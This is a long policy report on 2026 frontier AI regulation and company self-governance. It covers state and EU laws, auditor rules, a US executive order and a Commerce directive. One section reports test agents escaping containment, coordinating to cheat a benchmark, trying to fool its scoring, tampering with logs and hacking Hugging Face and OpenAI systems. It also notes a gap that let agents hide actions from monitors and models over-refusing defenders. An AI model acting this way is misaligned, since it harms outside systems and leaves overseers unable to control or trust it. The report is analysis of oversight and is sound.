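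The public will not soon know how well these laws work. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce their first anonymized summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders will learn about enforcement mainly from any lawsuits the attorney general files, since no one else can seek penalties. New York and Illinois can't penalize anyone under their laws before 2027.

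### Whether companies can be trusted to write the standard

People who fear too little regulation can fairly say that these laws let each company set the standard it will be judged by. The laws also give companies a reason to keep their standards vague. Suppose one developer promises to withhold a model until its filter blocks 99% of test questions about pathogens, and another promises "appropriate safeguards." Both then release models with filters that block 95%. The first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though both models pose the same danger to the public.

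There is some evidence that this is a real problem. In mid-2026, about five months after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that frameworks often still lacked measurable thresholds. The law was still new, and the institute's scorecard includes foreign companies that may fall below the law's cutoffs. Still, a duty to publish evidently did not lead every company to write a specific framework.

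New York's law may be slightly better on this point. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the two states require identical frameworks, but New York's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York's attorney general could argue that a vague framework does not comply. The law will be run by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more. That power makes it harder for developers to stay vague, though it also gives officials some of the discretion that critics of regulation worry about.

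The best reply to the complaint is that nobody yet knows what the standard should be, as Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds showed. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and legislators can later require the practices that turn out to work. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it becomes weak once better tests exist.

Illinois went beyond requiring disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the state's law with rules that rely on developers' own documents and reports. From 2028, an outside auditor will check each year whether a large developer has met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company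 may limit the auditor to reading them on its premises, without copying them or taking notes. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

These conditions are stronger than those of the chemical industry's certification program, because the public will see much of the report and the auditor has to assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The audit is worth having because it should catch a company that ignores its framework. Its central weakness, which the chemical program shared, is that it will not catch a company with a bad framework, so an auditor would find that the developer with "appropriate safeguards" had complied. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The law itself entitles state officials to see only the redacted report.

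### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about the people who do this checking. The first version of one of them, SB 813, was much closer to the private governance that Ball had proposed. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

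Legislators removed that protection. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and stricter ones for auditors to apply, but the legislature dropped the commission too.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization." The agency must consider auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review, and develop procedures for suspending or removing those that fail. Developers do not have to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.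 If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the new standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Without the protection from lawsuits, a company has less reason to volunteer for an assessment. The lack of protection may be for the best, because a lenient auditor could otherwise have sold a developer a defense against lawsuits from people its model had injured. But the developers most likely to seek an assessment now are careful ones that expect to do well, so the public learns least about the less careful ones.

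The companion bill, AB 1405, covers auditors who assess compliance with state law. According to the legislative summary published by CalMatters, the state must open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct such audits. People will be able to report registered auditors for misconduct.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 in committee, calling it "premature." According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative said that AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks, and that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that AI needed the same kind of public confidence.

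The comparison with finance partly supports the Chamber. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop, and an AI auditor has nothing comparable. But standards rarely appear before anyone has a use for them, and California left more than two years between signing the bill and opening the registry. The criteria due under SB 813 a year before the registry opens should help. A registry could do harm if buyers mistook registration for proof of quality, or if the rules kept out university researchers and small nonprofits that do some of the best testing.

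Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors, while California will register auditors even though SB 53 does not require audits. A developer could meet Illinois's requirement by using an auditor registered in California, which would make each law more useful.

### Paperwork and inconsistency

Critics on the other side say the states are adding paperwork and contradicting each other. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days and says that New York has created "another unique state standard." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that this standard reaches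 so far because any major frontier developer in the world has users in at least one of the three states.

For now, the evidence favors the second view. Larkspur can write one framework for all three states and one report for each model. The states' deadlines for reporting incidents start at slightly different moments, but Larkspur meets them all if it tells every state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. It also has to file two disclosure statements and pay its share of two agencies' costs. These extra duties are a nuisance, but they are far less burdensome than the 50 conflicting sets of rules that Altman described to the Senate.

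The cost is also modest relative to the companies' revenue. A hypothetical $5 million Illinois audit would cost the smallest company required to buy one 1% of its revenue, and Larkspur 0.25%. Start-ups below the cutoff would pay nothing. Only large firms have to fill in the demanding forms, which addresses most of the concern that they benefit when every firm faces the same paperwork.

The complaint is more convincing as a forecast. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and neither New York's nor Illinois's law caps the fees that a handful of developers must pay to fund the agencies. If ten more states copied the laws and each changed a definition, the burden would grow much faster than the benefit, because officials would learn little from the eleventh report of an incident that they hadn't learned from the first. Nobody has shown how much even the first three laws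 reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so supporters cannot justify the added burden by citing a large proven benefit.

All three laws contain a partial remedy. California and New York can let a developer report incidents under a federal rule if that rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with a comparable federal law in place of its whole act, but only if the federal law also required independent audits. No such federal law existed in September 2026. When Newsom signed the two audit bills, he said the technology demanded "sustained action from every level of government," according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). By then, Congress was considering bills that could override these state laws.

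### Europe's code, with an enforcer behind it

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all three make developers assess and disclose their own risks. The EU rules are backed by much stronger enforcement powers.

Since August 2025, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose what the law calls "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk.

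The law gives little detail on how to do these things, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that spells out one acceptable way. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law. Companies that refuse must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

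Like the American laws, the code's safety chapter asks for a framework and a report on each model, but developers send these documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which can dispute them. Developers also normally have to bring in outside evaluators. The code's reporting deadlines cover more kinds of incidents than the American ones. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model. Larkspur would therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it wouldn't have to report to California.

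The Commission could begin enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkspur could be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission had held these powers for only a few weeks by September 2026 and had hardly had time to show how it would use them.

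The EU's law also avoids rewarding companies for vague frameworks. It requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risk, so a company that follows its own weak framework can still be in violation. This makes the law stronger than the three state laws and closer to SB 1047. It also means officials have to decide how much risk is too much, with few agreed tests to guide them. As a last resort, they can threaten a recall. The Commission can't delay a release by withholding a permit, but a developer that fears a recall will pay close attention to what the Commission wants.

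### What the EU postponed

American critics had warned for years that the AI Act would be unworkable, and in 2026 the EU postponed a large part of it. The postponed duties concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending, and controlling safety features in machinery and medical devices. They apply to the companies that make such systems and, in many cases, the employers and banks that use them. The first duties were due on August 2, 2026, but a law that took effect on July 27 moved the deadlines to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported.

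This supports the overreach claim in one respect, because the EU had set legal deadlines before the technical standards for compliance were ready. A small business that sells hiring software would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the law meant, and then perhaps rebuild its product when the standards arrived. Europe's own lawmakers concluded that this was a bad idea, which is better evidence than a warning from a company subject to the law. Colorado had delayed its similar law for much the same reason.

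Lawmakers kept the duties, however, and changed the dates under pressure from industry and the American government. The delay may therefore partly reflect lobbying, and it doesn't show that the burden of the duties outweighs the harm they would prevent. The same law added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, so it wasn't simply a retreat from regulation.

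The EU did not postpone its duties on frontier models, which had taken effect a year earlier, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule. This difference weakens the argument, made by IBM in 2023 and by Newsom in his veto message, that government should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. Rules on uses reach thousands of businesses in dozens of fields, each of which needs its own standard, while rules on the largest models reach only a few companies, which already employ safety teams and had mostly written frameworks before any law required them to. The European experience is therefore a strong reason to be careful with broad laws on high-risk uses, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law like SB 53.

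Developers in Illinois have 18 months between the signing of SB 315 and the start of its audit requirement. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." If nobody has agreed on such standards for AI by 2028, Illinois will face the problem that led Europe to postpone.

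## April to September 2026: AI agents attack outside systems and companies pause work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their own agents had escaped from tests that summer. These incidents tested self-regulation more directly than any scorecard, because each company had to notice the problem, admit it and decide how much work to stop.

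### How the Hugging Face breach happened

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

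OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they found ways around both restrictions and left each other notes on an improvised message board. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some went looking for the answers on Hugging Face. Most already had a correct answer but kept going because they had read online that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

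The table uses dates from OpenAI's account and from its longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Gained internet access during training that OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and the message board |
| June 27 | Were misusing an internal OpenAI service | After an alert, OpenAI staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the test |
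| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Were still active inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
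| July 20 | | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The serious delay came before that, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to a break-in that began on July 11. By then, more than three weeks had passed since its staff let the test continue on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board, but it concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

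The July 19 alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, the company might have taken even longer to discover that breach.

### Promises that did not cover the failure

The breach happened while OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test for dangerous abilities, as it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would. It had also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, but nobody stole the model. None of the eight White House commitments specified how securely a company had to run its tests. The Seoul commitments came closer, because companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but each company decided for itself which risks were intolerable.

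It was also unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but only one kind of reportable incident on its list could have fitted: a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report if the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception. OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward, though staying silent would have been risky. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

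OpenAI also had tools that could have helped. After the breach, it ran records of the attack through the system that reviews agents' actions in its commercial products, and the system flagged many of the actions as dangerous. OpenAI had a reason to switch off safeguards that would have held the models back during a test, but a monitor that only alerted a person need not have affected the results, so it is harder to see why the company could not have run one. It has since put much more computing power into monitoring.

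Hugging Face's experience shows that an outsider can detect an attack without the developer's help. The company could probably have traced this attack to OpenAI eventually. But no outsider could have found out about the warnings in May and June, which are the most important facts for judging whether OpenAI was careful.

Outsiders depended on the developers to disclose the other cases too. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic's Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed cybersecurity test and got into the systems of three real companies. Anthropic made this public on July 30, and the tests dated back to April. Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to CNAS's *The White House’s Secret AI Rules* (2026). All these incidents happened during testing, so the White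 House commitments did not clearly cover them either.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, beyond the known cases, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents as of October 23. Much of this activity may have been minor, but an organization that had not noticed it would have learned of it only because OpenAI chose to search its records and get in touch.

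### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the breach. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

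METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the report notes it. The larger restriction was on what the investigators could examine. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13. The version published by Redwood Research gives a longer period, starting on June 26. Both periods leave out May, when an OpenAI team first saw the behavior, and the days after July 13, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also concentrated on the agents' behavior, although the public had at least as much reason to ask about the company's.

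METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. That seems reasonable, since airlines cannot choose which period before a crash investigators may examine.

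### What the pauses cost and what they proved

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training more broadly and moved resources to safety. That pause was over by September, when another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. This suspension ended on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some of its work after its agents attacked outside systems.

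No law required these pauses. OpenAI seems to have learned from the incident in June, when its staff left a test running after an alert. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an incident that, as far as anyone has reported, did much less harm than the one in June. People who believe that companies can restrain themselves can now cite these pauses as examples.

But a rival could hardly have overtaken OpenAI in 11 days, so the pause does little to answer Anthropic's argument that a company cannot reasonably hold back for long while others continue. Anthropic made that argument in February, when it dropped its general pledge to stop. Like OpenAI's other pauses, this one followed a failure, and it came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan for preventing another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

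OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again, and announced the decision three weeks later. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. According to The Tribune, the company then said it had found in its tests no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out routes that are hard to use or easy to detect.

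On October 22, METR and Redwood also reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

The record suggests that a leading company will pause work for days or weeks after an embarrassing failure. There is still very little evidence that one would pause for months, or before anything had gone wrong.

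### Amodei's case for slowing down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He would let them continue training, but wants them to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm that they have done so.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has started to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this. The breach shows that agents can cooperate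 in attacks nobody ordered, but it is weak evidence about how soon they could do so on that scale.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can cheat and deceive, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

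His plan has three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The first step makes the second more practical. If two rivals agree to slow down, each has reason to suspect that the other is secretly carrying on, and evaluators inside both companies could check. Coordination would also put a company that holds back at less of a disadvantage, since its rivals would be waiting too. But an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like what antitrust law is supposed to prevent. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He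 wants companies to start setting standards together in the meantime because legislation is slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Self-interest, China and those who want more

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mostly responsible for it.

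Some critics saw the essay as marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution could help. It also had a competitive reason to want a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up, and slowing everyone down could help them keep that lead. Altman's licensing proposal raised the same suspicion in 2023.

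The suspicion is reasonable, but Amodei could still be right. The main evidence for his concern is a competitor's account of its own failure. Some of his later positions would also go against Anthropic's commercial interests. In November he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and said states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal safety law. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite.

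President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." His objection applies most strongly to a company or country that slows down alone. Amodei answers that controls on chip exports and better protection against theft can preserve America's lead while its companies take more care. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies." With both governments unwilling, the second and third steps looked unlikely in September.

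Other critics think the plan is too weak. The group Irreplaceable began a campaign in December to halt all frontier development, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this objection seems to concern a pause by America alone, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. The question is fair because Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if China stopped too.

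In the November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." This is a significant concession from the head of the company that published the first safety framework of this kind.

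### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

Anthropic has taken Amodei's first step, the only one a company could take without anyone's permission. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started work inside Anthropic. The company reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it will show the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

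Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

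Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks over these terms. Thezvi praises the commitment but thinks neither company has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised.

The arrangement is still clearly better than six days of access to a period the company chose. Someone with regular access to OpenAI's incident reports might have seen the June 27 alert and asked why the test was still running. An outside evaluator might also have connected that alert with what another team had seen in May, which OpenAI's managers failed to do.

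It is less clear whether six people could keep up. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of practice behind them. Krell's firm sells security services, so he may be inclined to think that companies need more checking. For comparison, the nuclear industry's INPO sent about 20 people to inspect a single site.

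INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic should stop training a model, but it cannot make Anthropic stop. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, since no law requires it. The weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed most clearly was that nobody outside OpenAI could see the warnings. Embedded evaluators fix that, but the company still decides how to respond to warnings.

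## Summer and autumn 2026: voluntary federal review and the White House accord

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later his Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide. At the end of September, he and six technology executives signed a safety accord that created no legal duties. Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI, so the administration relied on invitations, persuasion and powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

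### Who tests a model, and what happens if a company declines

The order deals mainly with hacking. By the spring of 2026, the best models could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. At a House hearing on June 4, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that the developer of the most advanced model had judged it too dangerous for public release and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The order gives the government a role in this kind of early sharing.

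Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), several agencies design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

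Partners need a head start because AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. At the June hearing Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had found with its Mythos model and disclosed. That low rate also suggests that a month or two of early access may not be long enough for defenders.

A company can legally decline the review and faces no fine for doing so. A model cannot really fail, because the test determines only whether the model is covered, and the order sets no level of danger at which officials may forbid a release. The section on the review also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit.

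Declining the review may still hurt a developer. TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asks whether officials might use it to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on May 21 because he feared the order could weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, the draft he rejected would have required a 90-day review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* also gives 90 days but describes the review as voluntary. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22. Most likely, the review was always voluntary and the administration shortened it after companies complained that it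 would slow their releases.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Because the review focuses on hacking, it would also miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report test results on both dangers, starting when they trained a model. Trump's review applies before release, so it would probably not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

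Classifying the test itself makes sense, because if the NSA published it, developers could train models to score well on it and attackers could learn which abilities the government looks for. But the administration also kept the program's rules secret. On August 3 it announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits.

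On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The request was modest, because the government could publish the deadlines, the officials in charge and the companies' rights without revealing any test questions. Secrecy also made regulatory capture harder to rule out, because three of the largest developers had helped edit rules that the public could not read, although a White House official said the administration was consulting many more companies.

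### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

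The fullest account is a letter by five Democratic senators, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators had a political interest in criticizing the administration, but the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted all the restrictions on June 30.

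The department did not at first disclose its concern. The senators say it was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. If the jailbreak gave criminals easy use of a powerful hacking tool, a short shutdown may have been justified. If it unlocked only a few minor abilities, Anthropic could probably have fixed it while most customers kept working. Outsiders cannot tell which it did without seeing the evidence.

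Even if the danger was serious, the directive was poorly suited to it. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban on foreign users would have left much of the danger in place. The department presumably aimed at foreigners because it was using export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive technology from other countries. The directive stopped American misuse only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones.

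The directive did not violate the executive order signed ten days earlier. The order's ban on licensing limits only what the section on voluntary review authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A developer could therefore release a model relying on the order's promise of no mandatory permits and have it blocked under a different law the same week.

OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving a public order. On June 26 it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners after discussions with the administration.

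### What the senators wanted explained

Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff sent their letter on August 4. Citing the Hugging Face breach, they said the government could not be passive, but they objected that nobody could predict its actions. They asked, among other things, which standards officials used to restrict a model, which laws gave them that power, who made the decision, and how a company could present its own evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials told an isolated jailbreak from an ability too dangerous to release. They wanted answers within 30 days and, eventually, a law.

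The senators' main practical argument was that customers would avoid American models that might be withdrawn without notice and turn to Chinese ones. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 directive. That shows what some investors expected, but not that customers switched. Their other example was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, so the example is better evidence that excessive caution can hurt defenders than that the directive hurt them. The senators suggested that fear of the government might make companies too cautious, which is possible but hard to show.

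Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that businesses choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse. He added that China is also unpredictable and might stop giving foreigners its best models. The effect on America's lead was therefore probably smaller than the senators implied, though their complaint about fairness does not depend on the size of that effect.

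### When power without a statute is overreach

Officials can overreach even when there are almost no rules, because a company then cannot know what they will demand or prove that it has complied.

The libertarian Cato Institute makes this argument about the government's role after the September accord. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* asks whether companies that break their promises would face fines or, as Anthropic did, effective bans through export controls. Cato fears that undefined powers let officials punish a developer with little justification, and says a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already shown how easily officials could abuse such powers. The complaint is hard to dismiss as ordinary partisanship because five Democratic senators have made a similar one.

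Under a well-designed version of the license Altman proposed in 2023, Anthropic would have known the required tests before launch, received reasons for a refusal and had a chance to appeal. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's product off the market without any of these protections. Opponents of licensing fear that it would let an official hold up a release worth billions of dollars and demand something in return, but officials could already do this without a licensing system.

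The request to OpenAI raises a different worry, that a company may feel pressure to comply even when the government has no legal right to insist. The request may have been sensible, and OpenAI may have agreed with it. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two models in an afternoon, so officials had little need to threaten it. A company that wants federal contracts and permits also has good reason to go along. Outsiders may never learn about such a request, and no judge will review it unless the company sues.

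The administration can reasonably respond that officials cannot spend six months writing a rule if a flaw lets criminals attack hospitals, and that they may be unable to explain the danger publicly without helping the criminals. Congress had not created a power designed for AI, so the Commerce Department used an existing one. The restriction also ended after 18 days, while a bad statute can last for decades.

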